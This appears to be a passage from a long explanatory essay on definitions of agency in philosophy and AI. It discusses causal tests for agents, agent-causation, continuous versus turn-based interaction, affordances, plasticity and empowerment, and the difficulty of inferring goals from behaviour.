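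Modulation is also not enough for action. Suppose a wasp lands on a walker's neck at the edge of the cliff, and she flinches so violently that she falls off. Her muscles changed p just as the diver's did. The equation for Δp leaves out E, but the environment still affects Δp indirectly by helping to determine S, and here the wasp largely determined S. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that asymmetry doesn't fully account for action. They say a Parkinson's tremor meets the asymmetry condition, and they use their requirement of norms to exclude it.

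Barzegar and colleagues object that these conditions are not fully naturalistic because they still rest on notions such as action and norms. They propose instead that an agent is an information-processing system that models its environment in order to interact with it further. They require very little for modelling. Sorting incoming data into categories is enough, and by their own account four electrons with the right structure could qualify. This definition may avoid the word "action", but it doesn't help with the walker, who still models her environment while she flinches.

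The AI model can represent the diver even though it has no term for coupling. The state can record whether she is standing or falling. While she stands, P(s′ | s, a) depends on whether a is "jump" or "stay". Once she is in the air, the next state is nearly the same whatever she does. The person who slips chose "stay" but fell anyway because of P. Diving and slipping therefore differ in whether the change came through a or through P. But a modeller must already know that the diver jumped and the other person slipped to describe them this way. If someone described the flinch as a choice of "jump", nothing in the mathematics would reveal the mistake.

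### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which gives a way to test whether something is an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

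This definition handles the cliff example well. If someone had told the diver that the tide had gone out, she would have stayed where she was. The person who slipped would still have slipped, and the walker would still have flinched. The physical similarity of the descents no longer matters, because the definition depends on whether each person would have done something different had the consequences been different.

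Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experimental procedure using causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. D is the direction it chooses, X is the square it reaches, and U is 1 if it gets cheese and 0 if not, so the arrows run D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

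Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on the ones that feed into it. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that learns this will start to choose left. Changing the mechanism of U has changed the mechanism of D, so the graph needs an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, which runs from a consequence back to the choice that leads to it.

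The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the squares repeatedly. A change to a mechanism applies on every trial, and the experimenter observes the mouse's rule after its learning has settled. A change to an ordinary variable happens on one later trial, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt its rule. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. His watering habits may change if the lawn is replanted with grass that needs less water, but they won't if the grass changes on a single occasion after he has settled his policy.

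The discovery procedure has three stages:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all the others fixed and varies one of the pair. If the other responds, the graph gets an arrow.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of some variable V, the experimenter makes two checks. V's mechanism must still respond when W no longer affects anything further on, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything further on. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
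3. V is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and W is a utility, something the agent values for itself, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Terminal arrows also link the decisions and utilities that belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice's mechanism is not. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice. By this procedure, D is a decision, the mouse values the cheese, and it values its position only as a way to get the cheese.

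Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, some of them very strong. Every agent must choose the best available rule in every situation the experimenter creates, and must always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. No real mouse or laboratory meets these conditions, so the proof shows what the procedure would find in an ideal case. The procedure can also fail to distinguish agents. If a robot and a person share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Its results also depend on which variables the experimenter included.

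Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that everything would be an agent if having a utility that fits its behaviour were enough. If all outcomes have equal utility, every behaviour is optimal, so even the rock is a perfect maximiser. Describing the rock this way yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds rationally to some utility and behaves differently in at least two contexts.

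### The thermostat with its switch reversed

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. In the earlier example, the next temperature was T′ = T − 1 + 3a. Suppose someone reverses the effect of the switch, so that

T′ = T + 2 − 3a

The room now warms by two degrees when a = 0 and cools by one when a = 1. The thermostat still sets a = 1 below 20 and a = 0 otherwise. From 20 degrees the temperature goes to 22, then 24, and keeps rising. From 19 it goes to 18, then 17, and keeps falling.

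A second device stores how much the temperature changed the last time the switch was in each position. Below 20 degrees it selects the position with the larger stored change, and at 20 or above it selects the position with the smaller one. If the two are equal, it switches to the position it didn't use last. Before the reversal the stored changes are −1 for a = 0 and +2 for a = 1, so the device behaves exactly like the ordinary thermostat. The table shows both devices starting from 20 just after the reversal.

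| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Learner | 20 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 20 |

The learner makes one wrong move, finds that a = 0 now warms the room, and tries a = 1. With its rule now reversed, it repeats the old cycle of 20, 19, 21, 20 from step 3. With the same reward as before and γ = 0.9, its discounted return is about −7.2, compared with −180 for the fixed rule.

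Both devices sense a temperature and act on a room, so both are agents by Russell and Norvig's basic definition. Only the learner passes the causal test. Watching them in the original room could not have revealed this, because they moved the switch at exactly the same moments there. The AI model can represent the difference, because an agent function covers every possible history, including those in which the room warms with the switch at 0. But under the basic definition, that difference doesn't affect whether something is an agent.

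Even so, the learner's policy may not have adapted. Its program never changed, and neither did the function from its whole history to its next action. The rule from the latest temperature to the switch position did change, because it depends on two remembered numbers. The policy adapted only if we count the memory as part of the policy instead of part of the input. The same choice arises for language models. Companies usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once frozen, because it would pursue a different course only if someone retrained it. But MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If a frozen model tries a command partway through a task, gets the opposite of what the manual describes,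 and uses the command correctly from then on, it has done much the same as the learner. Whether it passes the test depends on whether we apply the test to one session or to the fixed function that the model computes in every session.

Kenton and colleagues also count an ordinary thermostat as an agent when it is taken together with the process that created it, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy may fail the test for agency while the training process that produced it passes. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

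This is convincing for the training process, which does the adjusting itself and would produce a new policy in a new environment. It is less convincing for the thermostat, because a hammer with its manufacturer would pass too, as would a rock with the plumber who chose it to block a pipe. If nails became softer, the manufacturer would make different hammers, and if the pipe were wider, the plumber would choose a bigger rock. The people do all the adapting in these cases, and the verdict gives no reason to treat the hammer differently from any other object they might use.

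It is also unclear what counts as letting a system know about a change. We can tell a person that the hot and cold taps have been swapped, and the learner finds out from the temperature. An engineer could "inform" the ordinary thermostat by rewiring it, but that looks more like building a new one. The causal definition needs to distinguish informing a system from redesigning it, and it is hard to say which of the two retraining a neural network is.

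The test can also be too easy. An engineer could give the ordinary thermostat a spare, reversed rule and a component that switches to it whenever the temperature is more than five degrees from 20. This device would recover from the reversal, but not from changes the engineer hadn't foreseen. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. A tester who tried many changes would soon be able to tell the device from a person, but would probably find the learner little better than the device.

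Kenton and colleagues' definition and Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions can classify the same system differently. The learner passes the causal test but does nothing to produce or maintain itself. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical by a fixed, inherited rule produces itself and drives its own movement, but it fails the causal test. If the chemical became poisonous, the bacterium would keep swimming towards it and die, though its species may adapt over many generations. Barandiaran and colleagues' example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. It might do better on the causal test, since it could stop approaching a chemical that no longer fed it.

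A system can also contain parts that pass the test separately. In actor-critic learning, a common reinforcement learning design, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each possible action, and another (the actor) picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, and the critic minimises its own error. Neither maximises the reward, although the system as a whole clearly seems to. Kenton and colleagues offer a simpler graph with one agent that does maximise it, and Jørgensen and colleagues justify this graph by showing that it is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. This matters for Barandiaran and colleagues, who say that an agent drives itself as a whole and is not driven by an isolated internal module. Under the causal test, the one-agent and two-agent descriptions can both be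 correct.

### An irreducible power to act

People sometimes act for no particular reason. A man leaving a station may turn left on a whim, and might have done so whatever the consequences. Such acts pose a difficulty for a definition of agency based on adapting to consequences. Some philosophers, including Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe, hold that spontaneous acts like this are possible and reveal what agency is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Agency*, they think reasons and intentions may influence an action, even decisively, but the power to initiate it is distinct from both.

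On one version of this view, agent-causation, the man himself causes his turn to the left. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor defended it in the 1960s, and O'Connor later. The cause is the man as a lasting thing, and his desires, his intentions or events in his brain cannot replace him in the explanation. Defenders of the standard theory of action disagree, because they think his initiating the turn consists in mental states or events of this kind causing it.

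The main attraction of agent-causation is that it includes the agent in the explanation of action. Critics of the view that an action is only the last in a series of events, each causing the next, say that on this view things happen in a person but the person doesn't do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. It would also apply to the causal graphs, since they contain only variables and arrows. Alfred Mele replies that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, so explaining an action by the person's own states doesn't leave out the agent.

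Agent-causation faces several objections. C. D. Broad argued in 1952 that it doesn't explain the timing of actions. A man who turns exists both before and after he turns, so his existence can't explain why he turns at that moment, and any change in him that does explain it is an event. Randolph Clarke considers the argument that things have their causal powers because of their properties, in which case causation by the agent reduces to causation by events. Donald Davidson objected that naming the agent as the cause explains nothing.

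Markus Schlosser's objection is about control. Suppose a driver keeps her car in its lane. An explanation in terms of events can include her seeing the car drift, intending to stay in the lane and correcting the steering. It can also explain why she has less control when tired, since she notices the drift later. Saying only that she caused the corrections through an irreducible power repeats that she was in control without explaining what her control consists in.

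A supporter of agent-causation can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that causation by events is no easier to analyse. This reply has some force against Davidson, but less against Schlosser, because control varies from one occasion to another and an unanalysed power doesn't explain why. Explanations in terms of events also have a serious problem, since an intention can cause the intended movement by accident (a "deviant causal chain"). But that is a reason to look for a better account of the events, and it doesn't show that agent-causation offers a better account.

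Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, looks for a position between these views. He treats agency as organised autonomy, found in everything from protocells to people. He rejects dualism but defends a kind of causation that doesn't reduce to a system's parts. This could make it less mysterious how a whole agent can be a cause, because one can study how a cell's organisation constrains its reactions. But to answer Schlosser, he would also have to show how that organisation gives an agent more control in some cases than in others.

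In the AI model, a whim could appear only as randomness in the policy. If the man turns left on half of his visits, his policy gives "left" a probability of 0.5, and so does the policy of a robot that uses a random number generator. The model therefore can't represent the difference that agent-causation is supposed to make. This would be a serious omission if agent-causation existed, but its defenders have yet to say what it would explain about the man that his states and circumstances don't.

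## Turn-taking with an environment and continuous interaction

In the perception, action and goal model, the agent and its environment take turns. The modeller lists the possible actions A and observations Ω at the start, and both lists stay fixed throughout the process. Chess fits the model well, because the board doesn't change while a player thinks and the rules fix every legal move. Catching a ball fits less well, because the ball keeps moving while the catcher decides, the eyes and the hand adjust together, and it is hard to say where one action stops and the next starts.

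### Perceiving as something an agent does

In the 1980s and 1990s, several roboticists and philosophers argued that most behaviour is more like catching a ball than playing chess. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that kept no map of their surroundings. Their sensors drove their motors through layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering about and avoiding obstacles. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot doesn't need to remember where a chair was if it can look again. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar claim about people, in what he called skilled coping. For example, an experienced driver usually changes gear in response to the sound of the engine and the feel of the car, without choosing from a list of movements.

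The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Agency* separates three claims that cases like these could support. The first is that some non-human agents have no mental representations, the second is that many human actions can be explained without them, and the third and most radical is that all actions can. The third is hard to believe, because someone planning next summer's holiday seems to need some way of representing a summer that hasn't happened yet. But even if it were true, it wouldn't contradict the AI definition, because an agent function doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent. A policy can use only the latest observation, so Brooks's robots are agents in the textbook sense.

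Sensorimotor accounts of perception, such as Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's, raise a different problem. On these accounts, perceiving something means exploring it with a practical grasp of how one's sensations would change if one moved. For example, someone who holds a bottle with their eyes closed touches it in only a few places, but feels a whole bottle because they know what they would feel if they slid their fingers up or down. In the AI model, by contrast, the agent simply receives an observation from the environment.

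The AI model allows more exploration than this suggests, because the probability of an observation, Z(o | s′, a), depends on the action a. Suppose a robot has one fingertip that reads 1 when it touches something and 0 otherwise. The robot can't tell a bottle from a box by a single reading, but it can by a long record of movements and readings, and its policy may use the whole record. The model can therefore represent active perception. However, each reading of 1 or 0 counts as a "percept" in the model, which includes no account of how a robot gets from these readings to perceiving a bottle.

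Dynamical accounts of behaviour, such as Randall Beer's, go further. Beer describes an agent and its environment with two sets of continuous-time equations, each depending on the state of the other system, much like Barandiaran and colleagues' equations for the diver. On this view, behaviour is a property of the coupled system and should not be credited to the agent alone.

### Shorter turns

A simple example shows what turn-taking can get wrong. A robot on a straight track is trying to stop at a mark. Its distance from the mark is x metres, and it controls its velocity u, so that

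dx/dt = u, with u = −kx

The constant k, here 1 per second, sets how strongly the robot reacts. If the robot adjusts its velocity continuously, it approaches the mark smoothly. Starting 1 metre away, it is about 8 centimetres away after 2.5 seconds.

Now suppose the robot looks at its position, sets its velocity by the same rule, and keeps to that velocity for a time h before looking again. During each turn it moves by −kxh, so

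next x = (1 − kh)x

| Length of turn | kh | Each turn multiplies x by | Position at the start of each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … |
| 1 second | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, … |
| 2 seconds | 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, … |
| 2.5 seconds | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, … |

With turns of 2.5 seconds, the robot overshoots the mark, and each correction leaves it further away than the last. A robot that adjusts continuously by the same rule never overshoots, however large k is. So the critics are right that timing can determine whether the robot succeeds.

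In this example, the robot eventually reaches the mark if each turn lasts less than 2 seconds, and shorter turns bring its path closer to the continuous one. After 2.5 seconds, it is 7.2 centimetres from the mark with turns of 0.1 seconds, 8.1 with turns of 0.01 seconds, and 8.2 with continuous adjustment. We can also explain the failure with long turns within the AI model. When a turn lasts 2.5 seconds, the next state is s + 2.5a, so a = −s is just a bad policy for that environment, whereas a = −0.4s would bring the robot to the mark in one turn.

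Shorter turns create some engineering problems, but these don't show that the model leaves out anything essential to agency. A designer who cuts the turns from half a second to a tenth of a second must also raise the discount factor, say from 0.9 to about 0.98, or the robot will give much less weight to what happens a few seconds later. Very short turns also make learning harder, because one bad choice that lasts a hundredth of a second has almost no effect on the total reward.

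The same arithmetic supports Beer's claim about coupling. Suppose a model boat follows the robot's rule with turns of half a second, and each command moves it five times as fast in water as in thick oil. Suppose also that in oil it behaves like the robot, so each turn halves its distance from the mark. In water, each turn multiplies that distance by 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the boat overshoots the mark and ends up further away each time. The boat is the same in both liquids, so whether it settles depends on the boat and the liquid together. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) makes the general point that nobody can tell whether a pattern of behaviour is adaptive without knowing the agent's environment. The AI model already allows for this, since a policy's score J(π) depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the policy.

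### Agents that gain new actions

It is harder to defend the fixed lists of actions and observations. People learn to write and to drive, and a microscope lets them see things they could never see before. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, make this kind of change part of what it is to be an agent. They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. For example, it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, three factors always influence what is up to an agent:

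- its accessible history, which is what this particular individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways it can interact with its environment, and which can grow;
- its external environment, which is everything that isn't part of the agent.

These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which change the factors in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that wants food may learn from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then start cracking every object it finds. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, because they seem to react the same way as others of their kind, whatever their individual experience. So bacteria are not agents for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, although Barandiaran and colleagues treat them as a clear case.

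They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. One of their examples is Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues built in 2023 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It used the language model GPT-4 with four modules, which searched the web, searched technical documents, ran code and controlled laboratory equipment. When someone asked for a reaction, it could look up the conditions, calculate the quantities and operate a device that heats and shakes the samples. But its repertoire never grew beyond the four modules, and it returned to its initial state after each experiment, so it had no accessible history.

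Their other main example, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, came closer. A language model controlled each character. Each character started with a paragraph about who it was, kept a record of what it did and whom it met, retrieved memories that seemed relevant, and planned its day. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them invited more, and some characters changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues deny that the characters have genuine agency. It was unclear whether the design would work in the real world, since the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or made up events.

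Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system with Coscientist's access to the world, the simulated characters' memory and the ability to adapt its own modules could be an agent. They expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out, so their verdict does not automatically apply to later systems. A language-model agent that writes a program, saves it and uses it days later has added to both its repertoire and its history. It is less clear whether it forms new goals, because writing the program may only have been a step in the user's task.

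A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, argues that language models already have a history, in their weights and in the text they are currently processing. The text could count as an individual's history while it lasts. The weights fit less well because every copy of a model shares them, so they are more like what a cat inherits from its species than what it learns itself.

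### Options that nobody can list in advance

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. What an object affords depends on the animal. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational models of affordance for robotics* that a person can drink from a coffee mug, a rodent can hide behind it and an insect can land on it. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) accordingly defines an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and an action as an affordance that has a name. This definition allows for affordances that nobody has recognised yet, which would be missing from any list of actions.

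In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody could complete such a list. A spoon can stir tea, dig a small hole or prop a window open, and we can never say that we have listed all its uses. They criticize Russell and Norvig's agent, which they understand as an algorithm that turns percepts into actions. They argue that an algorithm can't deal with an object's uses because nobody can define them in advance. They conclude that only organisms can discover and exploit new affordances, and that algorithms can't achieve artificial general intelligence.

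They think that something similar happens in perception. One of them came across a riddle in a mathematics department that looked like an algebra problem, but the easy solution was to count the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. To solve it, a reader has to see the digits as drawings instead of numbers. The reader then notices something new without needing a new observation in the AI model's sense. The loops were in the image from the start, and the reader came to use the image differently.

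Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop the argument using a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game, every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where they must first work out what matters. A paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium has to drill its way through something like syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with the flow around its body. The argument has four main steps:

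1. Before an agent can solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features of its situation.
2. In a large world, nobody can state in advance the set of features that might be relevant.
3. To find the relevant features, an algorithm would need a defined space to search.
4. Defining that space raises the problem of relevance again, and so on without end.

Organisms can pick out what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't use an algorithm to do it. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the ability to the way a living thing makes and maintains itself, which gives it goals of its own. Jaeger still defended this difference between organisms and AI in the July podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026).

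The regress in steps 3 and 4 would stop if something other than a search provided the first search space. A newborn turns its head when something touches its cheek, and it doesn't have to work out that the touch is relevant, because it has evolved to respond that way. Training might give a neural network a similar starting point. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the network then remains inside a frame that somebody else provided, but it isn't obvious that the newborn's starting point is different in kind. They also accept that algorithms can imitate the process, though never completely. This makes their claim hard to test, because they could call any success superficial.

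It also doesn't follow from step 2 that an algorithm can't find the relevant features one by one. A program that prints the whole numbers in order never has a complete list of them, but it eventually reaches every number. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects similarly to a related argument by Landgrebe and Smith. He thinks it shows only that general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* notes that people can see what an object could do even if they have never used it that way, and assumes that this insight must be computable from memory. That is a reasonable working assumption for a roboticist, but it is the point Roli and colleagues deny.

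### A list long enough for everything

A defender of the AI model can agree that nobody could list every use of a spoon. They can reply that people use spoons by moving their hands, and that a list of hand movements could be finite even if the uses are endless, just as a keyboard's fixed set of keys can produce any book. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) gives a version of this reply. It treats affordances as possibilities that exist whether or not anyone perceives them, so a chair affords sitting even if nobody notices. The agent forms its own estimates of these possibilities and chooses the action with the highest predicted utility and confidence. When the agent learns something new, it discovers an option it already had.

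*Emergence of Organisms* describes an apparent counterexample. Some robots sweep a floor with bumps near their recharging sockets, but they have no way to detect the bumps. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent in the right place to fit over a bump. It can now find the sockets faster, using an ability that no designer gave it. But if A is the list of signals that the robot can send to its motors, the dent added nothing to A. The dent changed what happens when the robot sends those signals, so its effect belongs in the transition and observation probabilities.

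The same reply works for language models. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that an agent's tools determine both its actions and the information it can get, so a new tool seems to bring new actions. But suppose A contains every string of text up to some length. Then the agent could always have written the tool's command, but the command would have done nothing until someone connected the tool.

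The main problem with this reply is the size of the list. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens each. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) notes that considering every possible action and its consequences quickly becomes intractable. Researchers therefore often shorten the list. *What can I do here?* (2020) does this with affordances, learning from data which actions are worth considering in which states. The paper compares this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and uses masks derived from human data to exclude many of the available actions. In practice, an agent with a huge fixed list often works with a much smaller one that changes with its situation. If the smaller list also changes as the agent learns, it is close to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call an adaptive repertoire.

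We also learn very little from a huge list about what the agent can do. A concert pianist and someone who has never touched a piano may have the same list of finger movements, so the list doesn't show that only one of them can play a sonata. To write a complete list, the modeller must also know every part the agent will ever have. If a robot will gain an arm next year, its list must already include commands for that arm. After the fact, a modeller can always write a list that covers everything the agent did. The AI model can therefore express the growth of an agent's abilities, but treating every new ability as if it had been on the list from the beginning doesn't explain that growth.

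### Learning without an end point

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues trace some of these gaps to habits in the field. They illustrate the first dogma, the environment spotlight, by asking for standard mathematical models of an environment and of an agent. The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process or one of its relatives, but there is no agreed model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action, is only one way an agent could work. They think the lack of an agreed model is partly why researchers struggle to study general questions about agents, such as where an agent ends and how limited resources affect it.

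The second dogma is the treatment of learning as finding a solution. A program learns backgammon by playing a huge number of games, and once it plays well enough, it can stop learning. The mathematics encourages this picture, since every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to look for. Abel and colleagues want researchers to study learning as adaptation too, where an agent keeps improving and may never reach a final answer. They admit that it isn't clear how to evaluate such agents. (Their third dogma concerns rewards as a way of stating goals.)

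The two pictures of learning overlap, because the solution to a problem can be to keep adapting. Suppose someone reverses the thermostat's heater at random, about once every hundred steps. No fixed rule from temperature to switch position will do well for long, but the learner from the earlier example will recover after each reversal. If a modeller treats the heater's current direction as a hidden part of the state, there is an optimal policy, based on the whole history, under which the agent keeps adjusting.

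Miehling and colleagues make adaptation a requirement for agency. Building on the causal definition by Kenton and colleagues, they say a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions affect outcomes, and adjusts its behaviour when those effects change. An ordinary thermostat fails this test, as it failed the causal one, but they think language models adapt by using earlier parts of a conversation.

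### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, offer a way to measure how much an agent and its environment influence each other. Empowerment, an idea from work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, is an agent's ability to influence what it will observe. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one. Plasticity is the extent to which an agent's observations can influence its actions. Both definitions use directed information, which for two sequences X and Y is

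I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the amount by which knowing the X sequence so far reduces uncertainty about the next Y, for someone who already knows the earlier Ys. If O stands for the observations and A for the actions, the definitions are:

- empowerment = the highest value of I(A → O) for any policy in a set Λ;
- plasticity = the highest value of I(O → A) for any environment in a set ℰ.

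Abel and colleagues extend directed information so that the observations and actions can come from any two stretches of time. Suppose a light is on or off at random each turn, with equal probability, and a device then presses one of two buttons. If the button always matches the light, the device's plasticity is 1 bit per turn. If the device ignores the light, its plasticity is 0. If it matches the light on half of the turns and presses a button at random on the others, its plasticity is about 0.19 bits per turn.

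*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a game of poker between two people, for example, the extent to which Alice's play responds to Bob's (her plasticity) is exactly the extent to which Bob's play influences Alice's (his empowerment). The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretches of time can't add up to more than a certain limit, so an agent can't have the maximum of both at once, though it can alternate between them. The paper's example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light follows a coin toss, so the mouse has a lot to learn and no control. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and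 learns nothing new from its observations.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This proposal is simple, but it oddly implies that an agent's environment must be an agent too, because by their own theorem, if an agent has some of both, so does its environment. The proposal has no equivalent of interactional asymmetry, the requirement that the agent in particular should modulate the coupling.

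Another difficulty, as Abel and colleagues point out, is that an agent has no plasticity in an environment without randomness, because its observations could not have been different. The room in the thermostat example has no randomness, so the thermostat has zero plasticity there, and so would a person working the switch. An occasional random draught would give the thermostat some plasticity. By the same reasoning, a single policy without randomness has zero empowerment, even if it controls the heater perfectly. Statistical measures of influence had the same problem with this switch. One can avoid it by considering all the policies the device could have followed, but then somebody has to decide which policies those are.

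Plasticity in this sense also doesn't require learning. The ordinary thermostat in a draughty room has some plasticity because its actions depend on the temperature, although its rule never changes. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how much observations influence the agent's policy instead of its actions. The ordinary thermostat would score zero on this variant, while the learner could score above zero in a room where the heater's direction sometimes changes at random. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) studies the original definition for a single agent in one specific environment.

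Abel and colleagues still rely on turns and fixed lists, since they assume discrete time and finite sets of actions and observations. But their set Λ can represent differences in skill that a long list of actions hides. If Λ contains only the policies that a person can currently carry out, the pianist's Λ includes playing a sonata and the beginner's does not. The beginner's Λ grows with practice, and empowerment may grow with it. However, the theory takes Λ as given, so it can measure the results of practice but doesn't explain how practice makes new policies available.

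## Whether goals are in the system or in the description of it

In the perception, action and goal model, somebody writes the goal down as a reward function. A designer who has trained a robot knows its reward function. Anyone else has to infer the robot's goal from its behavior, and it is far too easy to find a goal that fits. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, which one could describe as aiming at 20 degrees. One could equally describe a rock as aiming to convince everyone that it is a rock, or to roll down a hill.

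### Many goals for one behaviour

If the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal, just as the rock blocking the pipe was a perfect maximiser when all outcomes had equal utility. Stuart Russell discussed this problem in 1998, and again with Andrew Ng in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour.

Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much, because for any deterministic policy we can write a reward function that gives 1 whenever the system does what that policy does, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the policy gets a total discounted reward of 10, and any policy that departs from it in a situation that comes up gets less. Even a rock can be described this way, as maximizing a reward for behaving like a rock.

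The same problem arises with more sensible goals. The working thermostat from the earlier example cycles through 20, 19 and 21 degrees, and no other policy does better if the reward is −|T − 20|. The same is true if the reward is 1 when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. The thermostat then gets the full reward at every step, and any other choice would immediately take the room out of that range. Its behaviour therefore fits a goal of exactly 20 degrees and a goal of roughly 20 degrees equally well.

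An experimenter could try to tell these goals apart by installing a heater with a middle setting that exactly replaces the heat the room loses. A system that wanted exactly 20 degrees would use that setting. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments like this can identify a goal in principle. But this works only if the system sees everything relevant, acts optimally and carries its goal perfectly into each new environment, and they doubt that language-model agents do. The thermostat doesn't meet these conditions. Its rule only turns a heater on or off, so it would never try the middle setting, and the experiment couldn't tell the goals apart.

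If a system can make mistakes, an observer has to infer how well it pursues its goal as well as what the goal is. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour can then fit opposite goals. We could say that the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and always chooses the best action, or that it has the goal of keeping the room as far from 20 as possible and always chooses the worst. Both descriptions predict every movement of the switch. The usual remedy of preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because "always choose the worst" is about as simple as "always choose the best". They concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about how rational the system is, and that neither its behaviour nor a preference for simplicity can supply them.

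### The intentional stance

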